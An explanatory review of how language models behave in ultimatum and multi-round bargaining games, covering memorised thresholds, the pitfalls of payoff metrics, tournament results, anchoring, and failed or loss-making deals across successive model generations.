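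Replacing free answers with a list of options also changed 55% of the models' decisions across all the games. Some of these changes may be due to the limited choice of amounts. In the ultimatum game the options went up in steps of $5, so a model that would otherwise have answered $1 had to choose $0 or $5.

Kitadai and colleagues built 1,000 personas from the measured traits of survey participants, including their altruism and attitudes to risk. With these personas, models rejected low offers more often, and the distance between GPT-4o's decisions and the human ones fell by about two thirds. Gemini's decisions were closer to the human ones when the personas included six traits than when they included all 21, perhaps because it followed the longer list too literally and rejected offers too often.

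Emotional prompts can have a similar effect. In *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen 3 model rejected unfair offers more often when the researchers steered it towards sadness or disgust, as people in those moods do. A low threshold is therefore better seen as a model's default under a particular prompt than as a fixed preference.

### A memorised answer to the classical game

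A model that accepts every positive offer may have derived that choice from the fact that some money is better than none, or it may be repeating what its training data gives as the correct answer. Textbooks and papers discuss the game so often that a model can easily learn the solution without the reasoning behind it.

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these explanations in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* by adding a turn to the classical two-turn game. The first player makes an offer, the second makes a counteroffer, and the first accepts or rejects it. Rejecting the counteroffer still leaves both players with nothing, so the first player faces the same choice as a classical responder, and the selfish choice is again to accept any positive amount.

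Bianchi and colleagues set the final proposal to GPT-4 themselves, testing every whole number from 0 to 10 units out of 10 in 20 trials each. In the classical two-turn game, GPT-4 accepted almost every positive offer, including 1 unit, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name. In the three-turn game, its acceptance rate fell as the offer became less fair. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 had memorised the rule of accepting anything above zero and failed to apply it when the game looked different.

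This seems the most likely explanation for the change in behavior, but there are at least two others. In the three-turn game, the player who decides last also started with all the money. Accepting a low counteroffer would mean giving up most of it, which might seem less fair than receiving a small share of someone else's money. GPT-4 may also have misunderstood when the game ended. Bianchi and colleagues report that models often struggled with this, and a player who expects another turn has good reason to reject a low offer.

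The experiment shows that GPT-4 did not apply the selfish solution consistently, but not exactly why. Repeating the three-turn game with money that belongs to neither player at the start, and checking before the final decision that the model knows no turns remain, could help explain this.

Bin Tareaf changed only how many points the responder gets for rejecting an offer. Twelve open-weight models each faced nine fixed offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100. Rejecting an offer earned the responder nothing in the normal version and 40 points in the altered one. A responder who wants as many points as possible should accept every offer in the normal version but reject every offer below 40 in the altered one. Offers between 30 and 40 in the altered version are the most informative, because someone following the usual human habit of rejecting less than about a third of the total would accept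 them, while someone comparing the payoffs would reject them.

The only model that clearly passed was a small one trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. It was also the only reasoning model in the group. When rejecting an offer paid 40, it rejected offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more.

The other models failed in quite different ways:

- Qwen 3 32B had no clear threshold in the normal game. In the altered game it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although a rejection would have paid more. Bin Tareaf sees this as the clearest case of a memorised human threshold.
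- Qwen 3 14B moved in the right direction but not far enough. The highest offer it rejected rose from 25 to 33.
- Qwen 2.5 14B moved the wrong way. The highest offer it rejected fell from 33 to 10, even though rejecting had become more profitable.
- Qwen 3 8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when it could have had 40.
- Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 7B rejected nearly every offer in the normal game, where a rejection always costs money.

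Qwen 2.5 7B may have responded to the payoffs better than Bin Tareaf concludes. He counts it among the models that fell short, with a threshold that moved from 33 to 40, but he seems to define the threshold as the highest offer a model rejects. When rejecting pays 40, a model loses nothing by rejecting an offer of 40, so by that definition Qwen 2.5 7B's threshold roughly fits the payoffs.

The rejection rate alone would miss most of these differences. In the altered game, six of the nine offers are below 40, so a model that rejects everything gets at least two thirds of its decisions right without considering the amount. Similarly, a model that accepts everything looks perfectly self-interested in the normal game. Qwen 3 8B's choices in the altered game show that it wasn't maximising its payoff.

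Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised the experiment, and their answers did not predict their behavior. This is some evidence that knowing the game does not simply lead a model to follow a memorised rule, though a model could follow a familiar pattern without being able to name its source. All twelve models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The reasoning model's success is promising, but one small model is not enough to show that reasoning training caused it.

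### Why a responder's payoff is a poor measure of skill

Suppose $100 is at stake. One responder accepts any offer of $1 or more, and another rejects any offer below $30. The table shows what each earns from three kinds of proposer.

| Proposer | Responder who accepts anything | Responder with a threshold of $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Always offers $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Always offers $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Knows the threshold and offers exactly that | $1 | $30 |

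If the offer is fixed, a responder can only lose money by setting a high threshold, because the threshold can't raise the offer and leads the responder to reject some offers. The same is true in a one-shot game if the proposer doesn't know the threshold. But a proposer who knows the threshold has to meet it to earn anything, so a more demanding responder earns more.

Which responder earns more therefore depends on how many proposers know the thresholds. If a share k of proposers know them and the rest always offer $20, the undemanding responder earns an average of k × 1 + (1 − k) × 20 = 20 − 19k dollars, and the demanding one earns an average of 30k dollars. The demanding responder earns more when k is greater than 20/49, or about 41%.

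The proposer has to know the responder's threshold and also believe that the responder will stick to it. Subgame perfection rules out threats to reject low offers when players are self-interested, but a language model's threshold can be more believable because anyone with access to the same model and prompt can test it many times in advance. Such tests would show that GPT-4o, for example, accepts $1. That predictability makes GPT-4o easy to exploit, but it would benefit a model that reliably demanded 30%.

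In repeated games, proposers can also learn the responder's threshold from rejections. A responder who rejects $20 loses $20 in that round. If the proposer then raises the offer to $30, the responder gains an extra $10 per round and recovers the loss after two more rounds. The GPT-4 proposers in Guo's five-round games raised their offers after a rejection, so rejecting low offers could earn a responder more against some models.

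The benefits can also go to other players. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a population in which some players are AI agents. In the model, sustaining fair outcomes takes far fewer agents if they adapt their behavior to enforce fairness than if they are fair unconditionally. An individual agent's payoff would not reflect this wider effect.

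The payoff also doesn't capture everything a user might want. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people judged a model's rejection on someone's behalf to be no less appropriate than a person's rejection. Some users may prefer to turn down an insulting offer, and a model that accepted $1 for them would serve them badly even though it earned more.

The ranking of real models can reverse for the same reason. If each of Araujo and Uhlig's six models always made its average offer and applied its average threshold, GPT-5 mini would accept all six offers and earn 39.7% of the sum on average. Mistral would accept only its own offer and the small Llama model's, and would earn 21.7%. If every proposer instead knew the responder's threshold and offered exactly that amount, GPT-5 mini would earn 0.2% and Mistral 46.7%.

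## Payoffs when stronger and weaker models bargain over several rounds

Most of the payoffs so far were calculated by comparing one model's offer with another's threshold. In the multi-round ultimatum game, models play each other directly, make counteroffers and sometimes run out of time. Bianchi and colleagues ran a tournament of this kind in 2024, and *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with newer models. Some models earned more than others in both tournaments, but it is harder to tell how much of the difference is due to the model that earned more, how much to its opponent, and how much to the rules.

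### The rules of the game

Player 1, the proposer, starts with $100, and player 2, the responder, starts with nothing. They alternate for up to eight turns, starting with player 1. On each turn, a model can accept the other's latest proposal or suggest a different split. The game ends when either player accepts, and both get nothing if they never agree.

The models negotiate in writing through a program called NegotiationArena. On each turn, a model restates its money and goal, writes out its reasoning, and then gives an answer, a message and a formal proposal. The program hides the reasoning from the other player.

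Bianchi and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. Each pair of models played 60 games in each order, because moving first might be an advantage. The four models form twelve ordered pairs, so there were 720 games in total.

The paper lists each player's goal in this game as negotiating a split. In another of its games, where the players trade two kinds of resources, the goal is to maximise total resources. A model that settles for $50 in the ultimatum game has arguably done what it was asked, so a lower payoff doesn't always mean worse bargaining.

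### Who makes the last offer

The sum doesn't shrink between turns, so backward induction gives $99 to whoever makes the last offer that the other player still has a turn to answer.

With eight turns, player 2 moves last. Nobody could answer a new proposal on turn 8, so player 2 can only accept or reject player 1's turn 7 proposal. Player 1 therefore makes the last offer that can be accepted, and should keep $99.

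With seven turns, the advantage passes to player 2. Player 1 moves last and can only accept or reject, so player 2 makes the last binding offer on turn 6 and should end up with $99. In general, an even number of turns favours player 1 and an odd number favours player 2, so adding one turn moves $98 from one player to the other.

Other studies count rounds differently, which can make the same rule about who makes the last offer appear reversed. In the bargaining game in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026), a round is one offer and the reply to it, so the second player makes the last offer when the number of rounds is even. NegotiationArena's eight turns contain at most seven offers that the other player can answer, which makes them equivalent to seven rounds by this count.

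The prediction for NegotiationArena also depends on whether the ultimatum prompt limits how many proposals a player may make. Bianchi and colleagues printed a prompt with such a limit for their resource-trading game. If the ultimatum prompt allowed three proposals each, player 1 couldn't make an offer on turn 7, and player 2 would make the last binding offer on turn 6. But when Bianchi and colleagues analyzed a three-turn version, they gave the last offer to whoever moves on the second-to-last turn, which would be player 1 in an eight-turn game.

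A game without a deadline has a very different solution, worked out by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in 1982. Suppose each round of delay multiplies the value of the money by d, a number slightly below 1, and the player making an offer keeps a share x. If the other player refuses, the roles swap, and that player can keep x one round later, which is worth d·x now. The offer has to match this:

1 − x = d·x, so x = 1 / (1 + d)

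At d = 0.9, the player making the offer keeps about 53%, and this share approaches one half as d approaches 1. A pair of models that reasoned backward from the deadline would therefore split the $100 as 99 to 1, while a pair that treated the deadline as too distant to matter would split it about equally.

People who build bargaining agents seem wary of the first prediction. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent for a set of economic games played in language. When the sum barely shrinks, the agent uses the formula for a game with no deadline, even if there is one, because the exact answer jumps back and forth with the number of rounds. It also keeps its own share between 30% and 70% in such games. At the last chance to agree, but not before, it accepts any offer that leaves it better off.

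*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) makes a similar choice for its agent. When the opponent makes the last offer, backward induction can give the agent less than 40% of the money. The paper treats a concession that large as a mistake, because so many opponents settle for an equal split.

### Results from 2024

In 2024, player 1 nearly always earned more than player 2, except when player 1 was GPT-3.5. The table shows player 1's average payoff in dollars, with 95% margins of error. The averages include games in which player 1 earned nothing.

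| Player 1 | Against GPT-4 | Against Claude 2.1 | Against Claude 2 | Against GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 60.3 ± 3.1 | 60.4 ± 2.7 | 49.7 ± 6.5 |
| Claude 2.1 | 61.2 ± 2.9 | – | 67.8 ± 4.9 | 61.3 ± 7.9 |
| Claude 2 | 58.1 ± 2.5 | 70.6 ± 5.3 | – | 49.7 ± 9.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5 ± 6.5 | 60.0 ± 7.1 | 59.3 ± 4.7 | – |

Claude 2.1 was the only model that averaged more than $60 against every opponent. Bianchi and colleagues found that the Claude models opened with offers about $10 lower than the GPT models did, which left them more room to concede. The researchers adjusted their prompts to help Claude follow the format, so the comparison may favour the Claude models slightly.

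None of the averages is close to $99. Player 1 has the advantage, as backward induction predicts for eight turns, but a simpler explanation is that player 1 owns all the money at the start. Both models may treat the negotiation as a question of how much player 1 should give away. GPT-4's behavior in the three-turn game, where it rejected low final offers after starting with the money, also suggests that ownership matters. Repeating the eight-turn game with seven turns would separate the two explanations. If the advantage comes from making the last offer, it should pass to player 2.

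In games with GPT-4, player 1's share also rose with the amount at stake, reaching almost 79% when the players divided $10 billion. The deadline doesn't explain this rise, because in theory making the last offer is worth nearly the whole sum, whatever its size.

The table contains little evidence that newer models earn more. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 earned almost the same amount when they played as player 1 against the Claude models, although GPT-4 was newer and far more capable. GPT-4 averaged $60.3 and $60.4, and GPT-3.5 averaged $60.0 and $59.3.

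Player 1 tended to earn less when player 2 was a GPT model, because more of those games ended with no deal. The effect is clearest when player 2 was GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and Claude 2 both averaged $49.7 against it, even though they usually got the larger share when there was a deal. GPT-3.5's trouble with the rules contributed to these low averages.

### Why a high win rate can hide a low payoff

Bianchi and colleagues also report win rates. A model wins a game if it gets more than its opponent. The win rates exclude ties, which include both equal splits, where each player gets $50, and games with no deal, where both get nothing. They also don't reflect the size of a win, so getting $51 counts the same as getting $99.

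This invented example shows how far the two measures can diverge over 60 games.

| Results for player 1 | Win rate without ties | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 58 equal splits and 2 games at $51 | 100% | $50 |
| 60 games at $70 | 100% | $70 |
| 30 games at $90 and 30 with no deal | 100% | $45 |
| 20 games at $90 and 40 at $45 | 33% | $60 |

The player in the first row has the lowest average payoff but a 100% win rate, while the player in the last row earns $15 more on average and loses two thirds of its games. Only two games count toward the 100% win rate, so even the usual margin of error for 60 games would greatly understate its uncertainty.

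The tournament results were similar. As player 1, Claude 2 won 98% of its untied games against Claude 2.1 and 97% against GPT-3.5. Its average payoffs were $70.6 and $49.7.

Bianchi and colleagues found the same problem when they told GPT-4 to be cunning and insult its opponent. As player 2 against an ordinary GPT-4, the cunning version won 82% of the untied games. Without the instruction, player 2 almost never got more than $50. Yet the cunning version's average payoff stayed at about $49, because many more games ended without a deal. In one game they describe, it got $65. If that was typical of its successes, an average of $49 would mean that about a quarter of the games ended without a deal.

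The average payoff is the better measure for someone who wants to know what a model would earn, but it doesn't reveal how the money was lost. GPT-4's $49.7 against GPT-3.5 could come from equal splits in nearly every game, or from splits of $60 to $40 in 83% of games and no deal in the rest. GPT-3.5 would earn about $50 in the first case and $33 in the second. The missing piece is the share of games that end in agreement, since

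player 1's average + player 2's average = $100 × share of games with a deal

Any two of these three numbers determine the third. If a tournament reports only player 1's payoff, readers can't tell whether a low figure means that player 1 was generous or that the negotiation failed.

### How to read a payoff matrix

A payoff matrix gives the average payoff for every pairing of models. The largest payoff in it combines several effects, and separating them requires the rest of the matrix. Readers tend to focus on that one number, especially when a strong model is playing a weak one.

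Suppose a strong model and a weak model each play the other and a copy of themselves, and every game ends in a deal. These invented figures are the proposer's average payoffs.

| Proposer | Strong responder | Weak responder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | $55 | $80 | $67.50 |
| Weak | $45 | $60 | $52.50 |
| Average | $50 | $70 | $60 |

Each payoff is the sum of four parts:

payoff = overall mean + proposer effect + responder effect + pairing effect

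Proposers average $60 overall, which is above $50, so they have an advantage in this game whichever models play. As proposer, the strong model averages $67.50 and the weak one $52.50, which are $7.50 above and below the overall mean. Proposers average $70 against the weak responder and $50 against the strong one, or $10 above and below the mean.

Without a pairing effect, the strong proposer would earn 60 + 7.50 + 10 = $77.50 from the weak responder. It earns $80, so the pairing effect is $2.50. In a two-by-two matrix, the pairing effects always have the same size, and here they are +$2.50 when the models differ and −$2.50 when a model plays its own copy.

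The $80 therefore reflects the strong model's own bargaining less than it seems to. Of the $30 above an equal split, $10 goes to any proposer on average, and another $10 goes to any proposer who faces the weak responder. The strong model's own bargaining as proposer adds $7.50. Only the remaining $2.50 comes from this particular match, and that is the part that would measure a special ability of strong models to exploit weak ones.

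Averaging each model's payoffs as proposer and responder helps show which does better overall. The strong model earns $80 as proposer against the weak one and $55 as responder, when the weak model keeps $45. The strong model therefore averages $67.50 per game and the weak model $32.50. Two equally good players would each average $50 across the two roles, however large the proposer's advantage.

The same method works on the 2024 results, but it needs a least-squares fit. The matrix has no self-play games, so each model faces a different set of opponents and simple row averages aren't quite comparable. The fit, which finds the effects that come closest to all twelve averages at once, gives an overall mean of $59.4 and these effects.

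| Model | Effect on player 1's payoff as player 1 | Effect on player 1's payoff as player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | +$6.1 | +$6.3 |
| Claude 2 | +$1.2 | +$3.5 |
| GPT-4 | −$3.5 | −$2.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −$3.9 | −$7.1 |

Claude 2.1 earned the most as player 1, but its opponents also earned the most when it was player 2. Player 1 earned the least against GPT-3.5, which was the least reliable responder rather than the toughest. Player 1's payoff falls both when a responder holds out for more money and when it causes the negotiation to fail, so the payoff matrix can't be used to distinguish the two without the share of games that ended in a deal.

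The pairing effects are all below $4, and each is smaller than its margin of error. So there's no clear sign in 2024 that any model was especially good at exploiting a particular opponent.

### How many games it takes

A margin of error depends on how much the payoff varies from game to game. If s is the standard deviation, the usual measure of that variation, then the 95% margin after n games is approximately

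margin = 1.96 × s / √n

The margins in the 2024 table imply standard deviations between about $10 and $36. Failed negotiations quickly raise the standard deviation. If 20% of games end with nothing and the rest end at $60, it is $24, even though every deal is identical.

| Standard deviation | Margin with 20 games | Margin with 60 games | Margin with 200 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | ± $4.4 | ± $2.5 | ± $1.4 |
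| $25 | ± $11.0 | ± $6.3 | ± $3.5 |
| $36 | ± $15.8 | ± $9.1 | ± $5.0 |

Sixty games are enough to show that player 1 usually earns more than half, but often too few to rank two models. Against GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 averaged $61.3 and Claude 2 averaged $49.7, a gap of about $11.5. The margin of error for this gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, or $12, so the true gap could be zero or more than $20.

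Estimating pairing effects takes even more games because it involves four averages. In the invented matrix, the strong proposer earns $25 more against a weak responder than against a strong one, while the weak proposer earns $15 more, a gap of $10. With a standard deviation of $25 and 60 games per pairing, the gap's margin of error is about $12.7, so the experiment would fail to show that the strong model gains more from a weak opponent. An 80% chance of detecting the gap would require roughly 200 games per pairing.

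Running more games reduces only the random variation under one prompt, so it is better to run some of them with different wordings of the same game.

### The same game with models from 2025

Ríos and colleagues wanted to know whether better general reasoning had made models bargain in more similar ways. They tested six models available in late 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept the original prompts and followed the 2024 setup for the ultimatum game.

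They found no such convergence. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned noticeably more as proposer than the other models. It averaged $83.35 against GPT-4.1 mini, which was left with an average of at most $16.65 per game. The highest average in 2024 was $70.6.

Gemini averaged $83.35, so at most about one game in six can have ended without a deal. If more had, its average couldn't have been so high even if it took everything in the remaining games. GPT-4.1 mini must therefore have accepted very unequal splits most of the time. In that respect, this pairing is much closer to the predicted $99 than any pairing in the earlier tournament.

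The number of games is less clear. The original setup used 60 per ordered pair, but Ríos and colleagues played 20 per pairing in their buyer–seller game. An average of $83.35 fits both, as a total of $1,667 over 20 games or $5,001 over 60. Even with only 20 games and the most erratic results that could produce this average, the margin of error would be about $16, so Gemini's advantage over an equal split isn't due to chance. A comparison with another pairing that averaged, for example, $75 would be much less certain. Ríos and colleagues also single this pairing out from a whole matrix, and the most extreme of many averages is usually partly due to luck.

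Under the matrix method, the reported result that stronger models take more from weaker ones may combine two separate effects. Gemini earns high payoffs across its opponents because of a proposer effect, which would exist even if all the responders were equally capable. GPT-4.1 mini may also be a soft responder for every proposer. Exploitation in the narrower sense would require Gemini to earn more from GPT-4.1 mini than these two effects add up to. The distinction matters to someone choosing a model, because a soft responder loses money to every proposer, and avoiding Gemini wouldn't solve the problem.

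Ríos and colleagues also write that the models settle into different "strategic equilibria". The payoffs show different styles of play, but an equilibrium requires each model's strategy to be the best reply to the other's. One could test this by changing one player's strategy, for example by making GPT-4.1 mini refuse any offer below $40, and checking whether that player then earns more.

The two models behind the $83.35, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also differ in family and tier, so the figure isn't a comparison between an old model and a new one. Both were released in 2025, and GPT-4.1 mini, a lower tier of the GPT-4.1 generation, is newer than GPT-4o. The closest comparison in this set for the effect of a new generation is between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, ideally as proposers facing the same responders and then as responders facing the same proposers. The closest for the effect of tier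 is between GPT-4.1 and its mini version, or between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

### Whether family matters more than strength

Liang and Xu (2026) made this kind of comparison in a larger experiment with newer models and a different bargaining game. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, they had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts 9,840 times. The buyer and seller have to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knows how much demand there is for the product. The models reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, so failed negotiations hardly affect the division of the profit.

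Within a model family, the more capable model did better. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the profit and a GPT-5 mini buyer got 35.2%. This gap of 2.7 percentage points is small, and the two buyers differ slightly in generation as well as tier. Swapping which tier sells and which buys had a much larger effect, about 17 percentage points.

Liang and Xu found that, across model families, the developer predicted which model would get more of the profit better than capability did. The differences between developers also appeared in self-play, where neither side is stronger. Buyers averaged 40% of the profit when OpenAI models played copies of themselves, 50% with Google's models and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models.

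Self-play is therefore a better baseline than an equal split. The most capable Qwen model kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to models from other families, but Qwen sellers average only 30% against their own copies. Most of the shortfall from an equal split thus seems to come from how Qwen models sell, not from facing better bargainers. The 30% average covers several Qwen models whose results vary a lot, so the top model's own self-play share may not be as close to 27%.

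Liang and Xu told the models how quickly each side's profit would lose value with delay, and varied those rates. The rates accounted for 90% of the variation their design could explain in how the models divided the profit. Capability, the level of demand and who made the first proposal together accounted for the other 10%.

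## Why weaker models earn less

Payoff averages show which models earn less, but not why. To find out, researchers have to read the logs of individual games or change one part of a negotiation at a time. In the ultimatum game, a model can earn less only by failing to agree or by agreeing to a smaller share. In negotiations over goods, it can also earn less because a badly chosen contract reduces the total profit to be divided. Much of the best evidence comes from these negotiations, so not all of it applies to splitting $100.

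### Misreading the rules and the goal

Bianchi and colleagues found the most obvious mistakes in GPT-3.5. Besides the ultimatum game, they ran a sales game in which a seller owns an item that cost 40 units of play money to produce and a buyer values it at 60. Any price in between leaves both players better off. In 20% of its sales games, GPT-3.5 wrote that its goal was to sell the item for 40, which would earn it no profit.

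The prompt was partly responsible for the mistake. The seller's instruction named the currency but no amount, and the next sentence gave the production cost as 40, so GPT-3.5 seems to have taken 40 as the missing amount. The mistake may also have cost it less than one would expect. All four models got similar prices as sellers, and GPT-4 paid an average of only 41 across the different sellers, so even a seller that understood the goal could expect a profit of only about one unit against GPT-4.

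In one ultimatum game, GPT-3.5 started with all the money and offered Claude 2.1 $30 in exchange for $10. Claude 2.1 had no money to give, but it accepted, writing that the trade seemed fair and benefited both players. Claude 2.1 earned more as player 1 than any other model in that tournament, so a model can do well on average and still agree to pay money it doesn't have.

Some models released after 2023 still made rule errors. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three players traded coloured chips that each player valued differently, and players could only offer chips they held. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro managed this, but the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini could not reliably propose valid trades, so the researchers left them out. Both are lower-tier models, which may matter more than their age, and the prompts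 may have suited the older models better.

### When one model's error costs the other

A player's mistake can also hurt its opponent. In another logged ultimatum game, GPT-4 offered a fair split, but GPT-3.5, the weaker model, misunderstood the game and replied with an exchange of money that the rules made impossible. GPT-4 pointed out the error twice, but it also changed its own offer and ended up proposing to give away most of the money, which GPT-3.5 accepted.

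Bianchi and colleagues suggest that someone could use this deliberately to attack a more capable model. That's plausible, but they describe only one game and don't say how many others were similar. To test it properly, researchers would send GPT-4 valid and invalid versions of the same counteroffer many times and compare its next proposals. In 2024, the usual problem with a weak partner was probably that games more often ended with no deal, as they did against GPT-3.5.

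Newer models do not seem to have this problem when the weaker partner can follow the rules. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with GPT-5 mini in 480 of their supply negotiations. All 480 ended in a deal, and the mixed pairs made about as much combined profit as pairs of identical models.

### Anchoring and splitting the difference

Anchoring means the first number in a negotiation pulls the result towards it. To measure it, Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-4 play both sides of 100 sales games. The seller's cost was drawn at random between 20 and 40, and the buyer's valuation between 60 and 80. The rank correlation between the opening price and the final price was 0.72, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that a higher opening price always led to a higher final price.

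Ríos and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 and found correlations of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result does not depend on one temperature setting. From the lowest temperature they tried to the highest, the correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.92 for Gemini and from 0.71 to 0.90 for Claude.

These figures probably overstate anchoring. A seller with a cost of 40 has good reason both to open higher and to settle higher than a seller with a cost of 20, and this alone would produce some correlation in the 2024 data. Ríos and colleagues tried to allow for it by measuring each price as a fraction of the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation:

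normalised price = (price − seller's cost) / (buyer's valuation − seller's cost)

Normalising prices by cost and valuation can itself create a correlation. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at 45, so the opening price had no influence. With a cost of 20 and a valuation of 60, the normalised opening and closing prices would be 0.75 and 0.63. With a cost of 40 and a valuation of 80, they would be 0.25 and 0.13. They rise and fall together because both are calculated from the same cost and valuation. This is a concern here because Ríos and colleagues also found that opening prices clustered on 50 and other multiples of five, whatever the seller's cost.

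Liang and Xu's data show how large such distortions can be. When the buyer made the first offer, the correlation between the first and final quantity was 0.91. But buyers who expected high demand ordered about twice as much as buyers who expected low demand, from the first offer to the last. Within the two groups, the correlations were only 0.35 and 0.31. The correlations for payments stayed higher, at 0.69 and 0.63. Anchoring therefore looks real and has persisted in a newer generation of models, but the difference between 0.72 and 0.91 doesn't show that it has become worse.

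One habit that would produce it is splitting the difference. In the 2024 games, GPT-4's next price tended to be close to the average of the last two proposals. If both players always did exactly this after an opening price p₁ and a counteroffer p₂, the proposals would settle at

final price = (p₁ + 2p₂) / 3

If the seller opens at 60 and the buyer counters with 30, the next offers are 45, 37.5 and 41.25, and the price eventually settles at 40. If the seller opens at 90 and the buyer still counters with 30, the price settles at 50. The seller gains 10 units by opening higher, and neither the production cost nor the buyer's valuation appears in the formula.

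As a buyer, GPT-4 sometimes offered more than the seller had asked for. When Bianchi and colleagues raised the buyer's valuation to about ten times the production cost, the buyer's first counteroffer was higher than the seller's asking price in 41% of trials, compared with 11% in the ordinary game. Adding an instruction to be self-interested made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 treated meeting in the middle as a requirement of negotiating, regardless of the prices involved.

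Anchoring moves money from players who open timidly to players who open boldly, without reducing the total. The bolder player is not necessarily the stronger model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation and the highest payoffs as proposer in the ultimatum game. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, opened Liang and Xu's negotiations by claiming 82% to 92% of the profit, and averaged 67% when buying from other developers' top models. Anchoring seems to explain how a model profits from opening boldly, but not why some models open more boldly than others.

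### Failed deals and deals at a loss

The supply negotiations also make it possible to measure the profit lost to more basic failures. The buyer resells the product at $60 a unit, and the seller's cost is $30. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. The contract that maximizes expected joint profit is for 80 units when average demand is 80, yielding $2,161, and for 40 units when it is 40, yielding $961. Efficiency is the joint profit the two models create, as a percentage of this maximum.

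Liang and Xu had each of nine models negotiate with a copy of itself 240 times. They sorted the models into three classes and broke down the lost profit by cause. The losses below are in percentage points of efficiency.

| Class | Models | Failed deals | Loss-making deals | Poor terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Mid-tier | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | 0.02 | 3.43 | 3.59 |
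| Baseline | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.19 | 1.65 | 4.13 | 8.98 |

A deal fails if the models don't agree within ten rounds. It is loss-making if at least one side should expect to lose money on it. It has poor terms if it is profitable for both sides but sets the wrong quantity. When demand was high, for example, the baseline models ordered an average of 70.5 units and the flagships 77.7. Ordering 70 units instead of 80 gives up about 5% of the joint profit.

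Most of the baseline class's poor results come from two of its three models. GPT-4o mini accounts for 22 of the 24 failed negotiations in the experiment. It also accepted a loss, as buyer or seller, in 36% of its deals, and Qwen 2.5 14B did so in 20%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third baseline model, did so in only 3%, and its efficiency, 98.7%, was slightly higher than GPT-5.2's. It was the only baseline model with reasoning ability, but it is also newer than the other two.

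The logs contain simple arithmetic errors, stated confidently. One buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and wrote that this left a small profit margin, but its expected revenue was $2,161, so it would lose $239 on average. One seller offered 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that this covered its costs, but those costs were $1,350. The prompts told both sides to refuse any deal at a loss. Buyers broke this rule more often than sellers, probably because a seller only has to multiply the quantity by $30, while a buyer has to estimate sales under uncertain demand.

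Efficiency greatly understates the harm to the model that makes such an error. The buyer who paid $2,400 chose exactly the right quantity, so the joint profit was the full $961 and efficiency was 100%, but the seller made $1,200 and the buyer lost $239. This is why the baseline models' loss-making deals, 19% of their total, reduced efficiency by only 1.65 points, an average of about 9% of the possible profit on each of those deals.

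The table also doesn't account for delay. Flagship models took 3.25 rounds on average to agree and baseline models 2.75, and Liang and Xu's rules reduced each side's profit by 10% to 60% for every extra round. After these reductions, efficiency was 65.3% for the flagships and 65.4% for the baseline models, so the flagships' advantage disappeared. Whether this matters depends on how much an extra round reduces profit in practice. A few seconds of exchange between two programs may reduce it hardly at all, and in the multi-round ultimatum game the sum doesn't shrink.

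A model that makes all these errors can still earn a lot. When Liang and Xu doubled the retail price to $120, GPT-4o mini earned more as a buyer than GPT-5.2 ($2,782 compared with $2,059), even counting its failed and loss-making deals. They conclude that a more capable buyer doesn't necessarily earn its user more. But each model was buying from a copy of itself, so GPT-4o mini may have earned more only because its seller was weak. To test the claim, both models would have to buy from the same seller.

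Failed deals in consumer markets follow a similar pattern. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that most deadlocks arose because the models kept prolonging the negotiation. Deadlocks were especially common when weaker models, above all Qwen 2.5 7B, bought on a small budget. Buyers with a large budget tended instead to overpay, accepting the seller's price as soon as it fell within the budget.

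### Knowing what the other side wants

A model that avoids all these errors can still negotiate poorly. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether models profit from knowing the other side's priorities. A buyer and a seller, both run on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, the model, the warranty and the delivery date. Each had private weights for these terms. In some games, one or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities, with advice to concede only in exchange for something valuable.

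The researchers scored each deal from 0, no better for the player than walking away, to 1, the player's ideal contract. When neither side knew the other's priorities, buyers averaged 0.650 and sellers 0.446. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but sellers showed no sign of the gain that the information should have made possible. In the same experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained almost the same amount, 0.070, and the seller lost less.

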